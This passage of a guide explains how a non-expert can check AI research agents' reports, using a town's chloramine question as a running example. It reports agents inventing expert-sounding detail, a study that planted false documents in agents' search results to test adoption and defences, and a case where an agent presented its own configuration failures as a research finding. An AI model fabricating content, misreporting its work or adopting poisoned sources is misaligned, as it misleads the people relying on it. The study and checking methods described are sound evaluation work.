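Perplexity's agent reportedly fell from 90% to 5%, but the 5% figure is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues also report that it averaged 29 supported citations per report. Both numbers can be true only if at least one report had more than 550 citations, and the average in the original test was about 35. A fault in reading the links seems more likely than a sharp drop in quality.

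*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, reports citation-quality scores between 42% and 65%, which mainly reflect whether a report cites the primary documents. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks based on real requests from Perplexity's users, and about five criteria per task concern citations. A report that takes a company's revenue from an accurate news story could lose points for not citing the company's accounts, even though the story supports the claim. The 65%, which Perplexity's own agent achieved, is therefore not the share of its citations that support its claims.

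*DRACO* also shows how much a score can depend on the judge. The best system scored 70.5% overall when Gemini 3 Pro judged its reports, but 50.4% when GPT-5.2 judged the same reports.

Some tests are much more lenient. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a cited excerpt passes if it supports "some key points" of the statement. The 60% claim could pass because Halvorsen did study chloramine and did find a fall in trihalomethanes, although the average fall was 25%. Even a strict citation test does not check claims that have no citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025) therefore scores separately how many of the cited claims have support and how much of the report has citations. An agent could get a perfect score on the first measure by citing only a few easy facts.

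A newcomer who sees a product advertised as having "90% citation accuracy" should find out what counted as a citation, what counted as support and who judged it. Without this information, they can't compare the number with one from another test.

### Newer models and invented detail

Models released since the audit have not clearly solved the problem. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested systems that answer scientific questions. On an automated measure of whether citations are faithful to their sources, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 0.42 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking scored 0.53. These scores are similar to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the audit, but the audit used different tasks and a different measure.

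*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine research agents, several with models from the second half of 2026. On a 100-point scale for evidence, ChatGPT's agent with GPT-6 scored 86, Kimi's with Kimi K3 scored 77, Claude's with Opus 5 scored 70 and Google's with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. The score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and part of it comes from comparing reports with one another. A score of 86 therefore does not mean that 86% of the citations have support. The scoring system matched human judgments about which of two reports had better evidence in only 59% of 80 comparisons, its lowest rate for any quality it measured. The results suggest that current products still differ widely, but they don't include a support rate to compare with the audit's 39% to 77%.

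An unsupported claim may come from misreading a page or have no basis in any page. Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common type, at 19% of failures (not of claims or reports), was professional-sounding content that the evidence did not support, such as invented methods, terms or references. They call this "strategic content fabrication", although a reader can't tell from a finished report whether the system had a strategy.

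The next most common type, at 16%, was failing to gather enough information. The two types tended to occur together, which suggests that agents often fill gaps in their research with invented material. The official therefore has reason to check details that sound especially expert, such as an exact percentage or a named method, instead of taking them as signs of careful work.

### Checking support by hand

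A newcomer can do most of a support check, because it largely consists of comparing two texts.

1. Split the claim into separate facts. The chloramine sentence makes two claims, that the change lowers trihalomethanes by 60% and that this would bring the town's water within the limit. Halvorsen could support only the first.
2. Find the exact passage. Search the page for the number, then for the main terms, then for other ways of writing them, such as "THM" for trihalomethanes or "three-fifths" for 60%. Look in the tables and captions too. If the source is a long paper, read the paragraph around the passage as well as the abstract.
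3. Compare the passage with the claim on the six points in the table below.
4. Write down the result as supported, partly supported, not found or contradicted. If the source supports a weaker claim, replace the report's sentence with the weaker one.

The passages in the table are all invented. A report could cite any of them as the source for the sentence "Replacing chlorine with chloramine lowers trihalomethanes by 60%", but none of them supports it.

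| Point to compare | What Halvorsen's paper might say | Why it does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "fell by 25% on average, and by 60% in August" | The 60% is the figure for one month |
| Unit | "fell by 60 micrograms per litre, from 240" | This is a fall of 25% |
| Population | "fell by 60% in laboratory samples" | Pipes and storage tanks may change the result |
| Date | "fell by 60% between 1985 and 1988" | Treatment plants may have changed since then |
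| Hedging | "may fall by as much as 60%" | The 60% is the most that the author expects |
| Causal wording | "plants using chloramine had 60% lower levels" | Those plants may have had cleaner water to begin with |

Leung and colleagues planted 19 kinds of alteration in their test report. Many of them would show up in such a comparison, including wrong dates, places and names, numbers off by a factor of ten or more, old information presented as current, and specific findings stated as general ones.

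Leung and colleagues' own paper contains a real example. It states that, in an earlier audit, Onweller and colleagues benchmarked 14 models and found that support "drops by approximately 42%" between 2 and 150 tool calls. Onweller and colleagues also write "42%", so searching their paper for the figure finds a match, but their tables show that 42 is a fall in percentage points. Relative to its starting rate, GPT-5.4's support fell by nearly four fifths, and Claude Opus 4.6's by just over a quarter.

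The later sentence also leaves out which models the figure covers. Onweller and colleagues write that it is an average for two models, one of which fell by 62 points and the other by 22. Because the later sentence omits this just after mentioning 14 models, a reader would naturally take 42% as typical of all 14. The claim is only partly supported. Several people worked on both papers, so even writers who know a source well can lose a qualifier when they summarise it. A newcomer can find the mistake by reading the percentages carefully, without knowing anything about language models.

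One of the planted errors is harder for a newcomer to catch. The altered claim cites an online calculus textbook and describes a Taylor series, a tool for approximating a function near a chosen point, as a finite sum. The textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so a reader who finds the definition can see the contradiction. But calculus also has Taylor polynomials, which are finite sums and approximate functions near a point. A reader who found a passage about the polynomials first, and did not know that they differ from the series, could easily accept the claim.

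Technical wording causes the same trouble in other fields. Halvorsen might report a 60% fall in "trihalomethane formation potential", which is a laboratory measure of how much trihalomethane could form in a water sample under test conditions, not the amount in the town's tap water. Medical studies often report odds, which are easy to mistake for risk. If half of a group falls ill, the odds are 1 to 1. Cutting the odds by 60% brings them to 0.4 to 1, so about 29% fall ill and the risk has fallen by only 43%.

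A practical rule is to look up the source's key term whenever it differs from the report's, even by one word. If the official still can't tell whether the two terms mean the same thing, the claim should go on a list of questions for a chemist and not count as supported.

A failed check shows only that this source does not support the claim. The agent may have had a good source and attached the wrong one, as Hirsch and colleagues often found. The official can look through the other sources cited nearby before rejecting the claim. When a sentence has several citations, it helps to open them all, since the fact may be in only one of them. *DeepTRACE*, a method for auditing AI search systems, systematically checks statements against the listed sources in a grid.

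## Accurate citations, wrong conclusion: misleading sources and missing evidence

Suppose the town official opens Halvorsen's paper and finds the 60% average fall in trihalomethanes that the report cites. The citation passes the support check, but the council could still get bad advice. Halvorsen may be wrong, the research agent may have missed three larger studies that found a much smaller fall, or the result may not apply to a town that pumps groundwater. These errors are the top three rungs of the ladder, and comparing the report with its sources won't expose them.

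### One false document among the search results

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what research agents do when they find a credible-looking document that is wrong. For each of the 100 tasks in Du and colleagues' benchmark, a language model invented one false conclusion and wrote documents arguing for it. The documents took the form of papers, news articles, blogs or short posts, and their supposed publishers had high, medium or low standing. People checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records and confirmed that they were false. Zhu and colleagues kept 5,933 documents and inserted them into the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

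In one task, the question is how to model an electric field in computer simulations of catalysts when the molecule's orientation is unknown. According to the false documents, a program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword, "isotropic_field", that solves the problem automatically and improves accuracy by at least 17.3%. The documents also state that a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* called it the most reliable approach and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. A report that repeated these invented claims with a link to one of the documents would pass a support check, because the document contains them all.

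Zhu and colleagues ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own, not if it merely quoted or rebutted it. No report adopted the false conclusion when no false document was available, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more false documents made little difference, with the rate peaking at 61.0% with three and reaching 58.3% with five.

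Timing mattered much more. In a separate test with up to three false documents per run, agents adopted their false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search results, and in 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. The rate was 85.5% when the documents arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote the report. This is probably because an agent that sees a false document early may still find better evidence to replace it. A reader can't tell from a finished report which sources the agent saw last.

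The documents' format and publisher also influenced the agents. They adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and in 37.5% when they looked like short posts. They adopted it in 61.0% of reports when the documents came from high-standing publishers and in 46.2% when they came from low-standing ones. The writing was meant to be equally good for all publishers, so this second difference probably comes from the publisher's name and address.

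Google's research agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one misleading document and in 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues could not alter the agent's web search, so they supplied the documents as local files while it also searched the web. The agent may treat supplied files differently from pages it finds itself.

These rates do not show how often ordinary reports reach false conclusions, because every task had a false document written to answer it. Most of the tests used the most persuasive kind, a paper from a prestigious institution. How often agents encounter similar documents on the real web is unknown. The test was easy in another respect, because Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models with search had all identified it as misleading when asked about it directly. This excluded subtler falsehoods, which might fool agents more often.

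The three models that ran the agents were among those five, so the same model could reject a document when asked to judge it alone but accept its conclusion in the middle of a long research task. For a key claim, it is worth asking a separate question about the source, even if the agent appears to have considered it already.

A false document also has an advantage when it states an answer outright and the true answer has to be pieced together. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this conflict. Each task has two separate chains of records that lead to the same correct answer, though no single record states it. The test then adds one ordinary-looking document that states a different answer. If an agent solves the task without that document but gives the false answer with it, lack of ability can't explain the error. The official's question could easily involve the same conflict. The effect of chloramine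 in similar towns might have to be worked out from years of monthly water readings, while a supplier's brochure lists "60%" on its first page.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat information as unverified until a primary source or several independent ones confirmed it. The other used a second agent to search for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and correct the text. Without a defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. The range was 37% to 57% with the instruction, 20% to 58% with the second agent and 15% to 62% with both.

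With one of the three models, the two defences together did slightly worse than either alone. The second agent searched the same pool as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. The instruction is worth adding because it takes little effort, but more than a third of the reports in this test still gave the false conclusion.

### One-sided answers to contested questions

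An agent can also mislead with sound sources if it leaves out sources that disagree. *DeepTRACE* tested several AI search products and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. 168 of the questions were about contested public issues and came from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed the other 135.

The audit has eight measures. Three assess whether the answer is one-sided, whether it is overconfident, and how much of it addresses the question. Another three count the sources the answer lists but never cites, the statements that no listed source supports, and the sources needed to support the remaining statements. The last two measure how many citations are correct and how many of the possible correct citations the answer includes.

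To calculate the measures that depend on support, software builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to a judge model. A statement counts as unsupported only if the second grid shows no source supporting it. This test is more forgiving than Onweller and colleagues' audit, which checked each statement only against the page cited for it.

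An answer counts as one-sided if it has no statements for the position in the question or none against it. A one-sided answer counts as overconfident if the judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. The table shows results for five products. The first two columns cover only the contested questions.

| Product | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Statements no listed source supports |
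|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

The agents' answers sounded less certain than those of some ordinary AI search products. Perplexity's ordinary search gave overconfident answers to 81.6% of the contested questions, and GPT-4.5 with search did so for 70.7%. But Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided even though they never got the top confidence rating, so a reader who looks for the other side only when an answer sounds overconfident would have had no warning.

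The wording of the questions probably contributed to many of the one-sided answers. One question asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that answers the question as worded will list reasons why it can't. Neutral questions might produce more balanced answers. However, the test is lenient, since a long answer passes if it includes a single opposing statement. *DeepTRACE* also does not assess whether an answer is correct, and on a settled question a one-sided answer may be the correct one.

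The last column is less reliable than the other two. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements, of which about seven addressed the question. If 97.5% of those seven had no support, only about one answer in six contained even one that was supported. But the same table implies three or four correct citations per answer, so nearly all of them would have to be attached to statements that did not address the question.

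GPT-5's figures are also odd because the share of its statements that addressed the question (87.5%) and the share that had no support (12.5%) add up to exactly 100%. The same is true for GPT-5 with ordinary search and for ARI, a second You.com agent. Nothing in the definitions requires this, so the column may not measure the same thing for every product. The judge's verdicts on 100 pairs of statement and source also had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's, and *DeepTRACE* acknowledges that relying on a language model for this step limits the audit. GPT-5's lead over the others may well be real, but the exact percentages are too unreliable to quote.

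### Accurate results, wrong finding

Even an agent that has all the evidence can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get.

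*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked the 22% against the data would have found it correct. To notice that the explanation was wrong, the reader would have had to ask why so many runs returned no answer.

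Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models struggled to identify the key findings, reused existing ideas and tended to rely on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent whether its report has the right emphasis is a weak check.

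Epoch's tasks are few and reflect the needs of one organisation, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a report on water treatment would stress the wrong point. But people who do this work graded the results by hand, so they could notice misplaced emphasis, which software that compares sentences with web pages can't.

### Reading what others say about a source

The official can't grade a chemistry report the way Epoch's staff graded reports on AI, but can look for evidence outside the report. One way to do this is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other people say about it, usually in new browser tabs, before deciding whether to trust it.

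Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. The historians and students tended to stay on the site they were judging, and official-looking features that anyone can imitate often misled them. The fact-checkers left the site, and they also looked through a whole page of search results before opening any, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

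Accounts of the study describe the fact-checkers as the most accurate group but differ on how fast they were. A Stanford news release, reposted on NowComment, calls them the fastest. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, says they reached conclusions more slowly because they spent longer sorting through search results.

The study is encouraging for newcomers because the historians did badly even though they evaluated sources for a living. The fact-checkers did better because of how they used the web, which other people can learn. In a classroom trial described by Edutopia, students who had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading improved their scores by 71%, compared with 25% for students in ordinary classes. The original study was small, though, and it used websites about public issues, where other people have usually written about the organisation behind the page. A specialised chemistry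 paper may have attracted no comment.

For Halvorsen's paper, the official could search for:

- the title together with "retraction", "comment" or "reply"
- the author and institute, to see whether they exist and who pays for the work
- the claim itself on the website of a drinking-water regulator

Someone who has never simulated a molecule could catch the invented catalyst keyword the same way, by looking for "isotropic_field" in the program's official manual and searching for the *Nature Catalysis* review that supposedly supports it.

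Lateral reading is better for checking a source's reputation than for checking whether a particular number is correct. A respected institute can publish a wrong result that nobody has challenged yet, and an honest study by an unknown author may look suspicious because nobody has mentioned it. Lateral reading also does little to uncover evidence the report left out, because it starts from the sources the report cites.

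### Looking for what the report left out

A recent independent review of the field is the best place to look for missing evidence. In a systematic review, researchers state how they searched for studies and which ones they included, and their selection does not depend on what the research agent found. The official could search for "systematic review" with "chloramine" and "trihalomethanes", then compare the review's conclusions with the report's, including how much the result varies between types of water, and compare the two lists of studies. If the review relies heavily on three large studies that the report never mentions, the official has found an omission without knowing any chemistry.

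A review can also introduce topics that a newcomer would not have thought to search for, such as lead from old pipes. If a review of chloramine has a section on lead and the report doesn't mention it, the council needs to find out whether lead is a concern before it decides.

The review must be independent of the report. If the agent based its section on the same review, agreement between the two adds no evidence, so the official should check whether the report's bibliography lists it. The official should also check who wrote and paid for the review, because an association of chloramine producers could publish one too. A review misses anything published after its search ended, and it can reflect a bias across the whole field, for instance if researchers seldom publish disappointing results. Reviews can also contain fabricated references, as Topaz and colleagues' audit showed, and many narrow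 questions have no review at all.

Another way to find omissions is to ask the question again with the opposite assumption. If the official first asked why the town should switch to chloramine, they could start a new conversation and ask why switching would fail to bring the water within the limit. In an example from *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's research agent was asked about the same debate from opposite directions and gave a one-sided answer each time, in line with the question, so someone who read only one answer would have missed the evidence for the other side.

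The official should compare the evidence in the two reports and pay less attention to their verdicts. Any study that appears only in the second report should go through the checks already described. If the verdict changes with the question's wording, the first report's conclusion depended partly on how the official had asked. If both reports reach the same verdict even though one question was worded against it, that is mildly reassuring.

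It is only mild because both reports come from the same system, which may miss the same paywalled studies or find the same misleading document both times. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a new question would not have removed the false documents from the search results. The method can also make a question seem less settled than it is, because an agent told to find objections will usually produce some, however weak. Asking another model for objections has similar limits.

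### Counting origins instead of citations

Five pages cited for the same sentence may all have taken the claim from one place, which would make them weaker evidence than they appear. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, five false documents could appear under the names of five institutions, as papers or as blogs, and all repeat one invented conclusion.

A rough calculation shows why a figure's origin matters. Suppose each study has a 20% chance of getting a figure badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that three studies are all wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If three web pages copied their figure from one study, the chance that all three are wrong is still 20%.

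The official opens each source cited for a key claim and traces its figure back to the original measurement. Suppose the report cites a trade magazine, a supplier's brochure, a state agency's fact sheet and Halvorsen for the 60% fall. The fact sheet copies a sentence from the magazine, the magazine links to the brochure, and the brochure cites Halvorsen, so all four citations depend on a single measurement.

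When pages give no source, shared wording, the same unusual number or the same small error suggests copying, although two good studies can also arrive at similar figures. Searching for the exact number in quotation marks and a few of the surrounding words often turns up the earliest page. If the earliest page found neither reports an original measurement of the effect nor names a source, the official should not count it as evidence for the claim.

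Evidence from several origins can still share a weakness. Two papers may analyse the same set of water samples, or two laboratories may use tests that miss the same by-products. The official can catch shared samples by comparing the places, dates and sample sizes in the two papers, but recognising a shared gap in the tests usually takes a chemist.

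## Asking experts to check: the DeepFact study

The official can trace four citations back to one measurement but needs a chemist to judge whether that measurement was any good. The natural next step is to pay a chemist for a few hours. How much this helps depends heavily on what the official asks the chemist to do.

Medical journals have long tested expert readers with seeded errors, which are planted in a text to measure how many a checker catches. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts a larger test with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each of three papers contained nine major planted errors, and more than 400 reviewers read each paper. On average they found about three of the nine.

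A small recent experiment had a worse result. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four of them had only the paper and its code and could not use AI. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four could also question an AI agent that had access to the full record of the research. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, about a tenth of the total. Queen and colleagues had removed the easiest errors beforehand, and some of the unmatched problems may have been real faults in the paper. The second group also had records that the first group lacked, so the AI agent may not explain the whole difference.

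These reviewers had to search a whole paper for errors. Huang and colleagues instead asked their specialists to judge one marked sentence at a time, from a report on a question they had set themselves.

### Specialists working alone

The specialists were PhD students who had published in the field they were checking. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well, and three research agents wrote reports answering them. Each specialist kept the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each agent. This left 15 reports, so there were probably only five specialists.

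The experts labelled each of about 40 sentences per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, based on the wider literature and not just the cited source. If any part of a sentence failed, the whole sentence failed. For scoring, Huang and colleagues combined "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

Of the 621 sentences, 143 were claims with known answers, hidden among the rest to test the specialists. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped the names of two studies. In another, they changed a rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. In a third, they changed a trait from "among the factors" behind students' listening scores to the "primary factor". The other 23 were true statements on narrow points, which a language model and then a person had checked against the source. The specialists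 knew that the set contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, or 87 of 143, although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

### Ruling on disputes

An AI checker then judged the same claims. When it disagreed with a specialist, it gave its own verdict with reasons and evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. Huang and colleagues call this procedure "audit-then-score". They ran it three times, with a different checker each time. They told the specialists that both the checker's verdicts and the specialists' own contained mistakes, but not how good each checker was.

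| Round | What the specialists did | Known-answer claims judged correctly | Claims that needed their attention | Share of their total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checked alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Ruled on disputes raised by SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Ruled on disputes raised by DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Ruled on disputes raised by DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

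SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can search the web. DeepFact-Eval is a checker that Huang and colleagues built for this task.

They also traced how individual verdicts changed. The percentages in the next table describe only round 1, since they add up to the scores before and after that round. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of claims.

| Specialist alone | AI checker | Specialist after ruling | Share | Claims |
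|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

When the AI checker was right and the specialist was initially wrong, the specialist adopted the correct verdict in 32 of 40 cases (22.4% of all claims). When the checker was wrong and the specialist was initially right, the specialist resisted the wrong verdict in 19 of 23 cases (13.3% of all claims) and was misled in the other four (2.8%). The checker alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims (72.7%), so the specialist and the checker together did better than either did alone.

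The procedure did not correct the verdicts on the 16 claims that the specialist and the checker both got wrong. The scoring allows only two verdicts, so they had given the same wrong answer on each claim and there was no dispute to rule on.

The earlier finding that 27% of ordinary claims lacked support comes from the specialists' verdicts after the last round. The full collection has 944 claims, including 323 from computer science reports that Huang and colleagues' own team checked. The work took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. At the specialists' average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $13 per claim.

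### What the headline figures measure

Since 120 of the 143 known-answer claims were false, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 83.9%. The specialists scored below that both when they worked alone and after the first round of rulings. They did not know the proportion of false claims, so they had no reason to reject everything. But the 60.8% mostly measures how often they caught planted errors, so it does not mean they would be wrong about 39% of the sentences in a typical report.

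Working alone, the specialists must have caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. They made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 can have been false alarms, because only 23 of the claims were true. The other mistakes were false claims they accepted, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims. If they wrongly rejected, say, 5 of the 23 true claims, they caught about 58% of the errors. At those error rates, they would have been right about 73% of the time on ordinary claims, of which 27% were unsupported.

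After the last round, only 13 mistakes remained, so the specialists were catching at least 89% of the planted errors. Some of the improvement could have come from the specialists growing more suspicious, because anyone who rejects more claims will score higher on a set that is mostly false.

The specialists also saw the same claims again in later rounds, and Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that took a second look without AI. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the AI checkers' evidence from the effect of thinking again. The specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that the first checker also got wrong, but this doesn't settle which effect mattered, because without a dispute they probably had no reason to look at those claims again. In a further check about a month later, their verdicts on the ordinary claims matched their earlier ones 92.7% of the time, but the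 AI verdicts were visible then too.

The specialists had spent about two thirds of their total time checking claims unaided by the time the last ruling was in. The study did not test the procedure with an expert who is seeing both the claim and the objection for the first time, as a chemist whom the official hires for an afternoon would be.

The AI checkers also improved from round to round, so the rise from 80.4% to 90.9% reflects both more rulings and stronger checkers. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the specialists had ruled on only a random half of the disputes in each round, accuracy was 72.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the third.

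The published version of the study, by Huang and colleagues, concludes that experts are "better auditors than one-shot labelers". The results fit that conclusion, but the study compared experts who had help and a second look with experts who had neither. For a newcomer who can consult an expert only once, the 80.4% from a single round is a more realistic guide than the 90.9%. A stronger checker might raise that 80.4%, and a specialist who has not already studied the claims might lower it.

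### The AI checker

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to establish what a claim means in context. It then writes several search queries, retrieves documents and summarises them. Because a summary can leave out a decisive detail, it also checks each document for answers to specific follow-up questions. If there still isn't enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

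The table shows how often it and other checkers agreed with the specialists' final verdicts on the 621 claims. All the checkers except the one in the first row used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Price per claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | not reported |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five related claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
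| GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a checker | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| FIRE, the best of four older fact-checking programs | 58.5% | negligible |

About 60% of these claims were supported, so approving every claim would have scored better than all four older programs. Those programs mostly compare claims with short search snippets and tend to reject a claim when no snippet matches it. When the $1.16-per-claim version of DeepFact-Eval approved a claim, it was wrong about one time in seven. At December 2025 prices, checking all 200 claims in the official's report with that version would cost $232, or $42 if the claims were checked in groups of ten.

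The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised their verdicts after reading its arguments in rounds 2 and 3. Some of its agreement with them may exist only because it persuaded them. Tests on older collections, where it had no influence on the answers, gave mixed results. It matched 84.6% of the existing verdicts on a set of scientific claims called SciFact, but only 55% in ExpertQA, a set of AI answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues had experts recheck 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements without seeing either verdict, and their verdicts matched DeepFact-Eval's in 28. Its influence on the specialists is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 83.4%, but probably doesn't explain most of its success.

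Specialists can catch errors that DeepFact-Eval misses. One report said that a study had tested research agents on "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions require combining several facts, and it named three of these sets. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that the study used all three and approved the sentence. A specialist rejected it because one of the three, Natural Questions, consists mostly of questions that a single fact can answer. In another case, DeepFact-Eval approved a claim about an earlier study because the cited paper made the same claim. The specialist checked the earlier study and found that the cited paper had misdescribed it.

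### Using a few expert hours

Suppose the official can pay for three hours of a chemist's time. If the 25 minutes per claim split between rounds in the same proportions as the specialists' total time, an unaided check took about 17 minutes and a first-round ruling about 9. A chemist who has not read the report will need longer, so three hours might be enough for about ten rulings. The report has 200 claims, so the official has to choose carefully which ones to send.

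Huang and colleagues chose claims by importance and by risk. They rated importance from 5, for a claim without which the report's main conclusion collapses, to 1, for an irrelevant one. They took three quarters of their sample from the top two levels and gave extra weight to claims that an AI checker had already doubted. The official can similarly list the key claims and start with those that an earlier check left in doubt. The rulings can't provide an error rate for the whole report, because they cover only the most important and doubtful claims.

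Claims that combine several sources deserve a large share of the checking time. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and reads the literature. The scientists confirmed 82.1% of the statements taken from the literature but only 57.9% of those that interpreted literature and data together. The second percentage is very uncertain, since it matches 11 out of 19 statements, but it is consistent with Hirsch and colleagues' finding that errors multiply when an agent merges pages.

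For each claim, the chemist should get a short brief instead of the whole report. In this invented example, Halvorsen's paper does report a 60% fall, but from plants that treat river water:

- **Claim:** the report's sentence that switching to chloramine lowers trihalomethanes by 60% and would bring the town within the limit
- **Source passage:** the paragraph in which Halvorsen reports the 60%, with its page number and a copy of the paper
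- **Objection:** a passage from a review that found falls of 20% to 30% in towns that use groundwater
- **Local facts:** the town pumps groundwater, which now contains 150 micrograms per litre, and the limit is 80
- **Question:** is a fall of at least 47% likely here?

The question uses 47% because that is the smallest fall that would bring the town from 150 to 80. The chemist may be able to answer it without determining whether the true figure is 60%.

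The objection can come from the official's own search, from a second report with the question reversed or from an AI checker. It should include evidence the chemist can open, and the official should say plainly that either side could be wrong. The official should also give the chemist one or two key claims that nobody has objected to. In the DeepFact study, the specialist and the first checker were both wrong on the same 11% of known-answer claims, and checking only disputed claims would miss such errors.

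The official should ask for a verdict of supported, contradicted or inconclusive, together with the reason and a source. A newcomer can open the source and check whether the chemist has described it accurately, which isn't possible with a bare "looks fine to me". The chemist should be free to answer "inconclusive". One report in the study described reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, as the "most promising" approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The specialist found recent reviews that praised the method but none that established it as the best, and marked the claim inconclusive. Someone who had to choose between true and false might well have accepted it.

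### Testing the expert with seeded errors

The official can also include seeded errors among the claims, which requires no knowledge of chemistry. The official picks a sentence that has passed the support check, then changes a number, swaps two studies or removes a qualifier so that the sentence contradicts its source. The chemist should know in advance that some claims are altered, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did, but not which ones. The official must keep a list of the alterations so that none ends up in the advice to the council.

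A fair test also includes sentences the official has good reason to think are true. Otherwise, a chemist who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports two tests of an AI error checker. In one, the researchers planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see how many the checker missed. In the other, they had people review 316 problems it had flagged in 60 published papers to see how many were real.

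The size of the planted error matters too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They noticed 29% of the errors that moved a rating by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The official should therefore plant errors about as large as the ones that would change the council's decision, rather than small ones such as changing 60% to 58%.

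A three-hour consultation has room for about two seeded errors, which give only a rough indication of the chemist's reliability. A chemist who catches 90% of errors would miss both about 1% of the time, and one who catches 60% would miss both 16% of the time. If the chemist misses both, the official has good reason to doubt the other rulings. Catching both is much weaker evidence that those rulings are reliable, because the chemist who catches 60% would still do so 36% of the time.

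Paying reviewers can also encourage them to check carefully. *Pandora's Box* (2024) describes the ERROR project, in which psychologists pay reviewers to check influential papers and give them a bonus for each error they find. The bonus could tempt a reviewer to report trivial or doubtful errors, so the official might pay it only for errors the reviewer supports with a source.

### Finding the right specialist

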